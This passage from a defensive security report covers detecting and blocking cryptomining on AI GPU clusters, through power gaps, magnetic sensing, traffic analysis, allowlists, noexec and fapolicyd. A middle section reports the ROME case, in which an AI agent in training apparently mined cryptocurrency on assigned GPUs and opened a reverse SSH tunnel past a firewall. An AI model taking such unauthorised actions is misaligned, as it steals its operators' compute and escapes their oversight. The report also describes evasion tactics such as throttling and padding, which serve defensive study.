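An intruder can falsify a GPU's power readings but can't change how much electricity the mining uses. An out-of-band measurement, taken from outside the operating system, can therefore reveal false readings even if the owner doesn't know how the intruder falsified them.

Most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that can read the power supplies and has its own network connection. On many eight-GPU boards, it can also read each GPU over separate wiring, without using the driver or NVML. A meter in the rack or a probe around the power cable can also measure power. Gargiulo and Kulp used such a probe to tell one kind of GPU work from another.

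With a reading for the whole server, the owner calculates

$$\text{gap} = \text{measured power} - \text{power of the rest of the server} - \text{reported GPU power}$$

The SXM version of the H100 has a power limit of 700 watts, so eight of them can draw up to 5.6 kW. With SANSAR's false readings, they would report a total of 0.8 to 1.6 kW, which is 4 to 4.8 kW less than they draw at full load. If the library picks each GPU's number separately and spreads the numbers evenly over the range, the reported total will usually be close to 1.2 kW and the gap close to 4.4 kW.

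Some miners draw less than the maximum power. At 400 watts per GPU, the figure used earlier to estimate the electricity bill, eight GPUs draw 3.2 kW, and the gap between actual and reported power is 1.6 to 2.4 kW. A hijacker can shrink the gap further by slowing the miner down. The table uses three assumptions: an idle GPU draws 100 watts, power rises in proportion to mining speed up to 700 watts, and the GPUs report a total of 1.2 kW.

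| Mining speed | Actual GPU power | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6 kW | 4.4 kW |
| 50% | 3.2 kW | 2.0 kW |
| 25% | 2.0 kW | 0.8 kW |
| 8% | 1.2 kW | About zero |

The owner's chance of noticing depends on how well they can predict the power used by everything else in the server. The power used by processors, memory and fans can easily vary by hundreds of watts. If the prediction may be wrong by 1 kW, the owner will miss a miner running below about 30% of full speed. At November's prices for Pearl, mining at 30% on eight H100s would still have earned the hijacker about $20 to $28 a day. The owner may also miss somewhat faster mining, because lowering a GPU's clock speed usually reduces its power faster than its mining speed. Measuring each GPU's power separately removes most of this uncertainty.

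Running the miner at full speed for a few hours a night hides it less well. This would barely change a monthly electricity bill, but a meter that records power every minute would show a gap of about 4 kW while the miner ran.

The comparison doesn't work on a GPU that is already at its power limit. If a training job already draws the maximum 700 watts, a miner that shares the chip takes computing time from the job and adds little or nothing to the power draw. The owner would notice slower training instead.

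The management controller needs protection too. An intruder with root access can often send it commands from the node unless the owner has restricted this. Controllers also have security flaws, and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced fixes for some in its DGX and HGX systems, the company's main multi-GPU servers. A separate meter in the rack is harder for an intruder on the node to reach, but it usually can't show which GPU is using the power.

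### MagTracer

A power gap shows that a GPU is doing hidden work, but not what the work is. In *MagTracer* (2023), Xiao, Li and colleagues built a device that recognises mining from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables. They first wanted to measure the power directly, but this would have meant cutting wires, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

The field around a long straight wire is

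$$B = \frac{\mu_0 I}{2\pi r}$$

where $I$ is the current, $r$ the distance from the wire and $\mu_0$ a physical constant. A mining GPU can draw 30 amps, which gives about 100 microteslas at a distance of 6 centimetres, roughly twice the strength of the Earth's field. The prototype has a $3 magnetic sensor, a converter that takes 38,400 readings a second and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer. The parts cost about $40 in total. The device has no network connection, so an attacker on the server can't switch it off or change its readings.

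MagTracer looks for a rhythm in the field. A GPU can't compute all of a miner's hashes at once, so it takes them in batches, and each batch produces a small peak. The number of peaks per second is

$$f = \frac{\text{hashes per second}}{\text{hashes per batch}}$$

The size of a batch depends on how many compute units the chip has and how much fast storage each hash needs. For a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card with 28 units, a batch is about 22,400 hashes. At 33 million hashes a second, the field peaks about 1,473 times a second. The attacker's choice of coin isn't known in advance, so MagTracer accepts any rate from 827 to 1,628 peaks a second on that card.

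The device records for one second and cuts the recording into 75 pieces. For each piece, it checks whether the strongest rhythm falls within the expected range. A classifier then labels the GPU as mining or not mining, based on how many pieces contain the rhythm, how strong it is and how alike the pieces are.

Xiao and colleagues tested MagTracer on 12 Nvidia and two AMD cards. They also ran 80 legitimate tasks, including 13 kinds of AI training, and 36 of the 80 used more than 99% of the GPU. MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining recordings and wrongly flagged an average of 0.31% of the legitimate ones. It also detected five mining programs and several coins that were not in its training data, at rates above 98%.

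At that rate, a device that raised an alarm for every suspicious second would raise nearly 270 false alarms a day on each GPU running continuously. The tests don't show how often legitimate work would produce several suspicious seconds in a row. Jay Abbott, a security consultant interviewed by Communications of the ACM, asked for false-alarm figures on work that resembles mining, such as password cracking. The 80 tasks included five from cryptography, which only partly answers his request.

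Slowing the miner down helps an attacker less than one might expect. When the researchers made the miner pause for up to 77% of the time, MagTracer still caught at least 81% of recordings. Other tricks worked better:

- Running two mining algorithms at once cut the detection rate to 70.6%.
- Running the miner alongside demanding games and graphics programs, which left it less than about a fifth of its normal speed, cut the rate to below 50%.

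The device also works less well on cards it wasn't trained on. After training on the GTX 1080 Ti alone, it detected an average of 83.3% of mining on the other 13 models, and only 49% on the worst.

All the cards were consumer models, tested one at a time in a desktop computer. Xiao and colleagues also tried the device in a room with more than 30 servers running, where it detected 97.4% of mining and raised no false alarms, so magnetic noise from other machines may not be a serious problem. They suggest, but haven't tested, that one sensor in the middle of a server could cover all its GPUs, because the device works up to about 24 centimetres away and a standard rack is about 48 centimetres wide. Eight GPUs side by side would produce overlapping fields, and the sensor would have to detect one miner among seven training jobs.

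Pearl is probably a bigger obstacle. The rhythm appears only when a miner alternates between calculation and heavy use of memory, and it vanished when the researchers removed either part from the miner. Pearl's matrix multiplication uses memory much less heavily, so MagTracer as built might well miss the coin that pays best on an H100. *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues, has since applied unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled examples, to magnetic signals. A detector trained this way on a cluster's normal work might flag Pearl as unfamiliar, much as Kimpson's detector flagged matrix multiplication from the GPU's supply current.

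## Network traffic, and the AI agent that mined during training

A rootkit like SANSAR can hide a miner's connections from other programs on the node, but the traffic still has to leave the node, and the owner can record it at a firewall the intruder doesn't control. Miners send little data, and attackers can encrypt or redirect it, so checking for connections to known mining pools often isn't enough to find it. In one reported case, a firewall exposed GPU mining that researchers traced to an AI agent they were training.

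### What a miner sends

A miner can't work offline for long. Each puzzle includes the hash of the latest block, so work on it earns nothing once the network has added a new block. Pearl's network added one about every three minutes in mid-November 2026.

Before connecting to a pool, mining software usually looks up the pool's name in DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. If every node must use the cluster's own DNS server, the owner can check each lookup against a list of pool names. Alibaba Cloud's security service, for example, sends alerts when a server contacts a mining pool or a malicious domain. A lookup doesn't prove that anyone is mining, since a user may only have visited the pool's website. An attacker can avoid the lookup by giving the mining software a numerical address.

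The miner then sends its first Stratum messages, which are easy to recognise if they are unencrypted. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard ones for several coins. A Bitcoin miner sends "mining.subscribe", while a Monero miner sends a login that contains a wallet address. A firewall that reads packet contents can search for both. Finding the same wallet address on two networks suggests the same attacker.

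After that, the connection can stay open for days while carrying very little data. Shi and colleagues recorded 81,024 packets in 6,133 minutes of mining Ravencoin, a coin mined on GPUs, or about 13 a minute. Most of the mining packets in their data were no larger than 110 bytes, so a day of mining at that rate would use roughly 2 megabytes. Downloading one large language model can use tens of thousands of times as much. Mining therefore won't set off an alarm for heavy traffic. A better sign is a small exchange with the same outside address, repeated day and night.

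Legitimate jobs can produce this pattern too. Many researchers' training runs report progress every few seconds to an outside website that plots the results, and monitoring tools also send small, regular messages.

### Encrypted and relayed traffic

Most pools now accept encrypted connections, according to Shi and colleagues, and common miners such as XMRig support them. An attacker can also send the traffic through port 443, which encrypted web pages use and most firewalls leave open. Encryption hides the Stratum messages and the wallet address, but anyone monitoring the network can still see the server's address and the size and timing of the packets. The server's name is usually visible too, because most programs send it unencrypted while setting up the connection.

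An attacker can hide the pool's name and address with a relay, a server that passes messages between the miner and the pool. Shi and colleagues collected ten relay programs, including three from mining pools. Tesla's intruders similarly hid their pool behind Cloudflare, and the miner that Akamai found used a peer-to-peer network. An attacker who controls a whole cluster could put a relay on one of its nodes, so that a thousand miners would share one outside connection.

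| How the miner connects | What the owner can see at the edge of the cluster |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted, to a pool | Everything, including the account or wallet address |
| Encrypted, to a pool | The pool's address, usually its name, and packet sizes and timing |
| Encrypted, through a relay | The relay's address, and packet sizes and timing |
| Through a VPN or peer-to-peer network | The address of the VPN server or peers, and sizes and timing that other traffic may blur |

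### Recognising miners by packet size and timing

Shi and colleagues built CryptoCatch to find encrypted mining without reading the messages. About 40% of the mining packets they examined were 36 to 80 bytes long, and more than half were 105 to 110 bytes. In normal traffic, less than 10% of packets fell in that second range. CryptoCatch uses such differences as follows:

1. It separates the traffic into connections and divides each one into groups of ten packets.
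2. It calculates statistics for each group, such as the total size of the packets and how their sizes rise and fall.
3. A classifier made up of many decision trees labels the traffic as mining or normal.
4. If the label is mining, CryptoCatch contacts the outside server, sends the opening message a miner would send, and checks whether the reply looks like a pool's.
5. It adds confirmed pools to a blocklist.

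The classifier had an F1 of 0.99 in the main test and identified with 99.39% accuracy which of seven coins a miner was working on. But the researchers recorded the mining traffic themselves and took the normal traffic from a public dataset made in 2017, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two recordings apart.

A second, more realistic test used six hours of traffic from a university campus and included 150 mining connections and 27,924 normal ones. On a sensitive setting, the classifier caught 132 of the mining connections (88%) and wrongly flagged about 1,075 of the normal ones (3.85%), so only about 11% of its alarms were correct. Contacting the suspected pools removed every false alarm and kept all 132 correct ones.

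This second step looks like the most valuable part of the design. Shi and colleagues tried it on 149 pool and relay addresses, and 147 sent replies that identified them. The other two were browser-mining services that probably ignore anyone without a valid token. An attacker could set up a relay to do the same, and some private pool software already has settings that would help. The check could also warn the attacker, because it sends a message to their server.

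CryptoCatch might also produce false alarms on an AI cluster. It looks for fields called "id", "result" and "error" in the reply to its probe. These fields belong to JSON-RPC, a general message format that many AI tools also use. A tool that answers the probe with an ordinary error message could look like a mining pool. An owner could prevent this by checking for words that only pools use.

Shi and colleagues list VPNs, which add a layer of encryption to all of a machine's traffic, among the things that might defeat CryptoCatch. There is some evidence that a VPN alone isn't enough to hide mining. In *Cryptomining Makes Noise*, Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues (2019) studied Bitcoin, Monero and Bytecoin traffic with and without two commercial VPNs, and reported an F1 of 0.96 for a detector that uses only traffic patterns. A VPN connection that also carries large downloads would probably be harder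 to classify.

A hijacker can disguise mining traffic by padding the packets with meaningless data. Unlike slowing the miner down, padding wouldn't reduce the number of hashes, and it might add only a few megabytes of traffic a day. Shi and colleagues found that mainstream mining programs don't offer padding, probably because most miners have no need to hide. A hijacker who already runs a private relay could add it at both ends of the connection.

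Neither group tested on a GPU cluster. Compute nodes carry much less web browsing and video traffic than a campus network, which should reduce false alarms. But their automated traffic is more regular, so it may look more like mining.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist stops connections to known mining pools and allows everything else. It rarely interferes with users' work, and a fairly short list covers most public mining. For each coin Shi and colleagues checked, the ten largest pools had over 92% of that coin's mining power. But pools change their addresses, so the list needs regular updates, and it won't include a relay that an attacker has just rented.

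A firewall with an allowlist permits connections only to named destinations, so the owner can block mining traffic without knowing where the pool is or reading the traffic. This also blocks new relays and peer-to-peer networks, since they aren't on the list.

A single-purpose server may need to reach only a few destinations, but a research cluster needs to reach many. Researchers install Python packages, copy code from GitHub, fetch container images, and download models from Hugging Face and datasets from universities and cloud storage. A single download can involve several servers, because websites often redirect large files to a separate storage service. A package may require others hosted elsewhere. If the firewall's list of allowed destinations is missing one of these, the job fails, sometimes with an error message that doesn't mention the firewall.

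The main costs are staff time and idle GPUs. If 200 researchers each need one new destination a month and an administrator takes 15 minutes to check each request, the checks take 50 hours a month. If a blocked download stops an eight-GPU job at 8 p.m. and nobody notices until 8 a.m., the lost GPU time costs $263 at the October rental price of $2.74 per GPU per hour.

Owners can reduce these problems by keeping copies of popular packages and models on a server inside the cluster, and letting only that server fetch new ones. They can also start by restricting the nodes that run the same model all day, which seldom need to connect to a new destination. Researchers can download files on a separate machine that has wider network access but no GPUs.

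An allowlist still leaves gaps, because attackers use popular sites. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers kept their scripts on GitLab and GitHub, and PoeLLM's author hid a control server's address in a poem on GitHub. A cluster that permits those sites could download the malware, although the miner shouldn't be able to reach its pool. Broad entries are riskier. If the allowlist includes every address belonging to a large cloud company, an attacker can rent a relay there.

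Restricting a system to a single outbound path does not guarantee containment either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes an attack on an outside system by what turned out to be OpenAI's own models, during a test of their hacking skills. The test environment's only outbound path was a proxy for downloading software packages.

### The ROME case

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported the mining in *Let It Flow*, a long paper about training an AI agent called ROME. The paper appeared on 31 December 2025, but the incident received little attention until March 2026.

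ROME is a language model that carries out tasks using software tools. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The training system scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make the behavior in successful attempts more likely. An agent in this kind of training has to be able to write and run code.

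Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team first suspected a misconfigured firewall or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the researchers saw the agent start the tool calls and code that led to the connections. They report that it mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to training. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This is an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer get into the network past a firewall that blocks incoming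 connections. The task instructions didn't ask for mining or a tunnel, and the tasks didn't require either.

The team then classified the unsafe behaviour in its logs, built tasks that tempted the agent to break rules, and trained the agent on examples of safe solutions. The team also tightened the restrictions on the agent, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

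The account of the incident omits which coin the agent mined, how many GPUs it used, how long it mined and how much it earned. It includes no raw logs and doesn't establish that a pool accepted any of the work. The team's sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access, but the account doesn't specify which restrictions applied or how the traffic got past them.

ROME may not have been the model responsible. The incident appears in a section on preparing training data, and a commenter on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests it may have involved another model that was producing examples for ROME to learn from. The team's references to its reinforcement-learning records suggest the model was ROME, but the wording is unclear.

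### Why did the agent mine?

The team calls the mining and the tunnel "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects this to "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would find some of the same things useful, such as money and computing power. The LessWrong post goes further and claims that the agent decided money would help with its task, but as other users replied, the paper doesn't describe any such reasoning.

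Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* treats the mining as a way to get a higher score, and suggests that the agent may have learned about mining from its training data. The paper doesn't show that mining raised the score. Training may have reinforced the mining even if it didn't, because reinforcement learning can also strengthen a useless action that happens to occur during successful attempts. That could explain why an agent kept mining, but not why it started.

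The agent may instead have let an outsider in by accident. A commenter on *sfv's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, suggests that it may have installed a malicious software package, and points out that a reverse tunnel is of little use to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an attacker outside it. This explanation fits the tunnel better than the others do, and it fits the timing, since the agent would have installed the package by running a command. Attackers do use AI add-ons to spread miners. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails*, reports a warning from CNCERT, China's cybersecurity response centre, that malicious "skills" for AI systems can trick users into running mining software.

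A user in the first LessWrong thread also quotes a statement, attributed to Alibaba, that describes a much less serious incident. According to the statement, a model investigating high processor use on a server simulated a miner as a suspicious process, and nothing left an isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes real GPUs, an outside address and violations in several runs. The statement is second-hand and may concern a different incident.

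The matching times are good evidence that the traffic came from code the agent ran, but the evidence on why it ran that code is much weaker. News coverage adds little because it mostly repeats the paper. The most useful missing detail may be the wallet meant to receive the coins. A wallet already known from other attacks would point to an outsider, while one the agent had created for itself would be strong evidence against an outsider's involvement.

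TechRound, citing Forbes, notes that laws against cryptojacking don't fit this case, because the agent was running on Alibaba's own infrastructure. The mining still counts as resource hijacking in the broader sense of using computing resources without permission, much as it would if an employee had used the GPUs for a private job against the company's rules.

### Why a search for a break-in would miss it

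If the agent mined without an outsider's help, there was no stolen password or exploited software flaw to detect, because the team had given the agent the ability to run code. If a malicious package caused the mining, an attacker was involved, but the first step would still have looked like the agent's normal work.

The checks on processes and scheduler records would also have trouble detecting the miner, for much the same reasons that they miss an insider. The miner would have the same parent processes as the agent's legitimate code, and the GPUs it used were already assigned to the training job. Coding agents also install packages and run newly written programs so often that alerts for new program files would go off constantly.

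Comparing the GPU readings with earlier runs might not help much either. The team's training software switches GPUs between generating the agent's attempts and updating the model. Most attempts finish quickly, but a few take far longer, and many GPUs are nearly idle until those finish. The load therefore rises and falls irregularly even without a miner, and a miner could run during the idle periods.

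The firewall caught the traffic because it checked what left the servers, regardless of who or what had permission to use them. But the alerts alone led the team to suspect an intruder. They linked the alerts to the agent only because they had timed records of its actions. The sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so a cluster owner would also need to record which one opened each connection. The firewall's log may not show this if the environments all share one outside address.

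An allowlist should be easier to use for this kind of training than for a researcher's account, because each of the team's programming tasks comes with a container and tests that determine what software it needs. The owner can download most of that software in advance and give the sandbox either no internet access or access only to an internal copy of approved packages. If those limits hold, they stop both the mining traffic and the tunnel, whatever the agent's reason for starting them.

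## Blocking programs at runtime

A network allowlist can keep a miner from reaching its pool, but the intruder's programs still run on the node, where they can read files and look for passwords. An owner can also block the programs themselves. This works well on servers that run the same software for months, but badly on research clusters, where ordinary AI tools write and run new code all day and killing the wrong job can cost more than a miner would.

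### Alerting, killing and refusing

A security tool that finds a suspicious program can alert somebody, kill the program, or refuse to let it start.

An alert leaves the miner running until a person acts on it. Park and colleagues mention a miner called WatchDog that ran undetected for two years. Automatic killing is much faster, so the mining itself hardly matters. At November's Pearl prices, eight H100s would earn seven to nine cents in the 85 seconds that CryptoGuard takes to find a miner. But in that time, a script can schedule a task that restarts the miner, save spare copies in other directories and send the node's cloud keys to another server. Miners that keep changing their process IDs are also hard to kill.

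Some tools shorten the gap by sending the kill signal from an eBPF program inside the kernel as soon as the suspect process makes a particular system call. In *Signaling from within*, Haesbaert tested what such a signal prevents. Linux lets a system call finish, then checks for signals before the program continues. When Haesbaert killed a program for trying to create a file, the program died but an empty file appeared anyway. Killed programs also renamed, deleted and truncated files on all four file systems tested. They failed to write data on three of the four, and failed to start a new process on both test machines.

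A signal sent as a miner starts should therefore kill it in time, because the kernel checks for signals before the miner runs its first instruction. Killing a program for something it does later is less reliable. For example, a script that has saved a scheduled task under a harmless name could rename it into place with its last system call before the signal kills it.

Refusing the system call avoids the problem, because the call returns an error and the kernel never carries it out. According to *Enforcement*, part of the manual for the eBPF security tool Tetragon, an owner who must prevent an operation should combine the kill signal with an error. A mistaken refusal may also do less damage than a mistaken kill, since the program is still running and may be able to continue its work.

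### Noexec directories

An administrator can mount /tmp, /var/tmp and /dev/shm with the noexec option. The kernel then blocks attempts to start programs or load compiled libraries from those directories. The option takes one line of configuration per directory and doesn't depend on recognising a miner. On /dev/shm, it would have stopped the miner that Akamai found.

Noexec blocks programs based only on where the file is stored, so an attacker can save the miner in any writable directory without the option. It also doesn't affect memory-only files, which the PostgreSQL attacker used.

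Interpreters leave a bigger gap. An interpreter such as Python reads code from a text file and runs it. The kernel refuses to run a script directly from a noexec directory, but a user can start Python and give it the script's name. The kernel then checks only Python, which is installed outside that directory, and Python reads the script as data.

*Executability check* (2024), a page of the kernel's documentation, describes a partial remedy added in Linux 6.14. Before running a script, an interpreter can check whether the kernel would allow that file to run as a program. The check takes noexec directories into account, according to the description of the change published by Openwall (2024). Two settings specify whether interpreters should run only files that pass the check and whether they should refuse code that a user types in or puts on the command line. Both are off by default and have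 no effect unless the interpreter's developers add support for them.

Python's developers seem unlikely to add such a check soon. When a user proposed it in *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a thread on the Python developers' forum, the reply was that it probably wasn't "on the table currently", partly because it would imply a promise of security that the project doesn't have the staff to keep. An owner can build a modified version of Python with its own checks, but then has to maintain it. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a kernel proposal from August 2025 posted on Patchew, also describes how somebody could change a script after the check and before the interpreter has finished with it.

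Even if Python fully supported these checks, Ray would still be open to attack, because a Ray job's code can arrive over the network with no script file for the kernel to check. The setting that blocks typed code would probably also break Jupyter notebooks, where researchers type code into a web page and send it to Python a few lines at a time.

### Allowlists of trusted files

Red Hat's and Oracle's versions of Linux include fapolicyd, a service that allows trusted files and refuses others. Oracle's *About the File Access Policy Daemon* describes the process:

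1. When a program tries to use a file, the kernel holds the request and notifies fapolicyd.
2. The service looks for the file in a database of trusted files, which automatically includes everything from the system's package manager.
3. If the file isn't in the database, the service applies a list of rules, which can depend on the user or the kind of file.
4. The kernel then either allows the request or returns a "permission denied" error.

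fapolicyd controls which files can be opened as well as which can be run, so it can stop Python from reading an untrusted script. Red Hat lists this among the default policy's aims, along with preventing attackers from starting programs through the runtime linker, the component that loads programs and their libraries. fapolicyd would still not block Python code that arrives over the network, as Ray's does.

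The system's package manager doesn't install most of the software researchers use. Oracle says an administrator has to manually trust files installed by tools such as Python's pip, and the same goes for programs that users compile. On a research cluster, that could mean approving every new package and script. An administrator could exempt researchers as a group, but that would also exempt a thief with a researcher's password.

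By default, fapolicyd doesn't check whether somebody has altered a trusted file, according to Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*. It can compare the file's size or hash, but Oracle advises against this because the check makes the system more likely to lock up. Leaving the check off probably matters little, because an intruder usually needs root access to alter a trusted file and could use that access to turn fapolicyd off.

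A more serious gap on clusters is that fapolicyd may not monitor the shared storage. Ubuntu's manual page lists ext4, xfs and tmpfs as the file system types it monitors by default, but clusters often use others, such as NFS or Lustre, for home directories. A miner in one of those directories would run normally until an administrator added that type to the list. Containers are also awkward because fapolicyd has no list of trusted files for the inside of an image. In older guidance, ComplianceAsCode, a project that publishes security settings for Linux, warned that fapolicyd could cause problems with starting and running containers, and that configuring it badly could make the whole system unusable.

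### Kernel security policies

SELinux and AppArmor, which many Linux systems include, limit what each program may do. SELinux labels every process and file, and a policy specifies which processes may use which files. AppArmor's policies mostly use file paths instead. With either, an owner could let Ollama read its models and use the GPU but not open a shell or run anything from /tmp. An intruder who got in through Ollama would have the same limits.

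These policies don't check whether a program is trustworthy. As Oracle points out, SELinux doesn't check how a file got onto the system, so a miner with an acceptable label can run. The policies also restrict only programs that somebody has written rules for. Writing rules is manageable for a model server, which does a few predictable things. Researchers' accounts often have loose rules or none, because nobody can list in advance what they will need.

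Security tools can also attach eBPF programs to the kernel checkpoints that SELinux and AppArmor use, and refuse requests there. The rules can depend on the container or the parent process, so an owner could stop a model server from opening a shell while still letting researchers open one. Haesbaert calls this the preferred way to restrict programs, but notes that it was fairly new at the time and worked mainly on Intel and AMD processors. Haesbaert was testing kill signals as a substitute on other processors and older kernels.

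### Limits on containers

An owner can make a container's own files read-only, so that an intruder can't save a miner there. But most software has to write somewhere, so the owner usually attaches a writable directory for temporary files. An intruder can run the miner from that directory unless it is mounted with the noexec option.

A security tool can block any program that was not in the container's image, which is the blocking version of the Falco rule described earlier. This stops a downloaded miner even if the container is writable, but it has the same gaps as the Falco rule. If the tool checks only when programs start, an attacker could also build the miner as a library and load it into Python.

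With image signing, the owner's build system signs each approved image, and the cluster refuses to start a container from any image without a valid signature. This would prevent an intruder who found an open Kubeflow dashboard from starting a container from an unapproved image. But signing doesn't control what runs inside a container after it starts, so it wouldn't have stopped the ShadowRay attackers, who submitted jobs to clusters that were already running. It also achieves little if researchers can sign their own images, because someone who steals a researcher's account may be able to sign images too.

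### Why AI clusters suffer most

Security rules for ordinary servers can break legitimate AI jobs. A typical web server runs code compiled in advance, but AI software often compiles code while it runs, to suit the model and the GPU, and some of it uses temporary directories.

Triton is a language and compiler for writing GPU code in a style similar to Python's. The first time a job needs a function, Triton compiles it and saves the result in a cache. Triton also needs a small library that runs on the CPU and passes work to the GPU. The source code of Triton, in a version adapted for Huawei's Ascend chips, shows how it makes such a library:

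1. Triton writes a short C program in a new temporary directory.
2. A C compiler turns the program into a library in the same directory.
3. Triton copies the library to its cache.
4. Python loads the library from the cache.

In *_build*, SomeoneSerge (2024) edited the same compile command in Triton's main version. Only the last step needs a directory that allows code to run. The default cache is in the user's home directory, so Triton should work even if /tmp is mounted noexec.

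The same code can fail when a researcher uses it through torch.compile, an optional PyTorch feature that speeds up a model by compiling parts of it. According to Ulgen and Larsen's *Compile Time Caching Configuration*, torch.compile saves its results in a directory under /tmp named after the user, and moves Triton's cache there too unless the user has chosen another place. If /tmp is mounted with noexec, Python then can't load the library. Changing one setting moves the cache and fixes the problem, but the researcher first has to work out the cause. PyTorch without torch.compile should be unaffected if it is installed outside /tmp.

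Ray puts the files it downloads for a job under /tmp/ray, according to Ray's *Environment Dependencies*. Plain Python scripts should still run from there, because Python only reads them. Packages with compiled libraries, which include many scientific ones, would probably fail to load. The kernel would refuse to start a copy of Python that a job brings with it, whether in a conda environment (a self-contained set of software) or among the job's files.

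Installing packages can fail too. In *Install blocked by `noexec` set on `/tmp` directory*, Lettman reported an installation that broke on clouds with strict security settings because one package had to compile part of itself, and the process tried to load the newly built library from `/tmp`. Precompiled packages usually avoid this because pip only unpacks them into their final directory.

The table summarises what should happen if all three temporary directories are noexec. Lettman's report supports the pip entry. The rest are inferences from where each tool puts its files.

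| Task | Where the code loads from by default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pip building a package from source | /tmp, for some packages | Can fail |
| PyTorch without torch.compile | Where pip installed it | Works |
| torch.compile | /tmp | Fails until the user moves the cache |
| Triton used directly | Home directory | Works |
| Ray job with only Python scripts | /tmp/ray | Works |
| Ray job with compiled packages or its own Python | /tmp/ray | Fails |

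Moving the caches to home directories fixes these failures, but it also gives an intruder with a researcher's account a place to run a miner. It is better to compile and install everything in advance. Ray recommends a prepared container image for production work. *Enabling cache for torch.compile*, a page in the documentation for the language model server SGLang, describes running a model once to fill the cache and then copying the cache to other machines. Neither method suits a researcher who changes the model several times a day.

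Leaving the compiler out of an image, a common precaution, can also cause trouble. In *Build VLLM without installing gcc?*, a user reported that the model server vLLM wouldn't start properly without gcc. The user had wanted to remove the compiler because it relied on a package with many known vulnerabilities.

Blocking methods also don't inspect the GPU code that does the mining. To the operating system, compiled GPU code is data that a program reads from a file and passes to the driver. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) proposes a check for one kind of GPU code, Triton kernels. Triton normally reuses a cached file without checking whether somebody has changed it, so Red Hat's engineers wrote an extension that verifies a signature first. When they overwrote part of a signed file with random data, the next run stopped with an error.

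The extension can't sign code as Triton compiles it, so the owner has to run the job on a small scale, test the compiled code and then sign a copy. PyTorch and vLLM keep their own caches, and after the first use they load code from those caches without checking the signatures. In the demonstration, Triton also compiled anything missing from the signed cache. With that setting, the signatures protect approved code from tampering but don't stop anyone from running new code, including mining code.

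### The cost of a wrong kill

Killing the process on one node of a large training run stops the whole run. Suppose a run on 4,096 GPUs saves a checkpoint every 40 minutes. A wrong kill loses an average of 20 minutes of work, and restarting might take another 15. At October's rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, those 35 minutes cost

$$4{,}096 \times \frac{35}{60} \times \$2.74 \approx \$6{,}550$$

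A miner that takes over eight GPUs for a day costs the owner

$$8 \times 24 \times \$2.74 \approx \$526$$

Wrongly killing one program therefore costs as much as leaving the miner running for about 12.5 days. The rental price doesn't change this comparison because it affects both costs equally.

The result changes if the miner is on one of the nodes in the training run. If it makes every step take 10% longer, a day's training takes an extra 2.4 hours on all 4,096 GPUs, which costs about $26,900. Even then, the owner may be able to wait until just after the next checkpoint and restart without the suspect node, which loses only the 15 minutes of restarting, or about $2,800. Someone can check whether the alarm is real in the meantime. Waiting makes less sense if the intruder might be copying model weights.

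Blocking a program during a run can lose as much work as killing one. PyTorch reuses compiled code when a model receives data of the same shape as before, but a new shape can make it compile again hours after the job started. If the kernel then blocks the new code from loading, the whole run may crash. A block in the first minute loses much less work, so it is worth making jobs do all their compiling at the start.

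### When blocking pays

Considering only computing time, blocking is worthwhile when

$$m \times L_{\text{miner}} > w \times L_{\text{block}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of miners the policy would stop each year, and $L_{\text{miner}}$ is what each would have cost before somebody found and removed it. The policy would also wrongly block $w$ legitimate jobs a year, at a cost of $L_{\text{block}}$ each.

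Suppose the policy stops two miners a year, each on eight GPUs. The table shows how many mistakes would cancel out the benefit. The last column uses the earlier example of an eight-GPU job that stops at 8 p.m. and leaves its GPUs idle until morning, at a cost of $263.

| Time to remove a miner without blocking | Yearly loss from two miners | Wrong kills of the 4,096-GPU run | Eight-GPU jobs blocked overnight |
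|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1,050 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 10 days | $10,500 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 30 days | $31,600 | 4.8 | 120 |

If an owner usually removes miners within a day, automatic blocking would lose money if it mistakenly stopped the large run more than about once in six years. If miners usually last a month, the owner could accept nearly five such mistakes a year. Faster responses to alerts therefore weaken the financial case for automatic blocking. False alarms, which are common when miners are rare, also weaken it.

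The risk of losing keys and model weights can reverse the result. If each of the two intruders had a 5% chance of stealing something whose loss would cost $1 million, and blocking would prevent the theft, the benefit of blocking would rise by $100,000 a year. That would pay for about 15 wrong kills of the large run, even if the owner always removed miners within a day. The 5% and the $1 million are invented, and few owners could estimate their own figures with much confidence. But for a company whose main asset is a model, the expected loss from theft will probably exceed the loss from mining.

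The theft should be counted only if blocking would prevent it, and often it wouldn't. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the intruder copied the keys before downloading the disguised program, so blocking the program would not have prevented the theft. An intruder who can submit Python jobs can also read and send files without starting any new program. Keeping keys and weights away from nodes that don't need them would help in both cases.

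### The case for and against strict blocking

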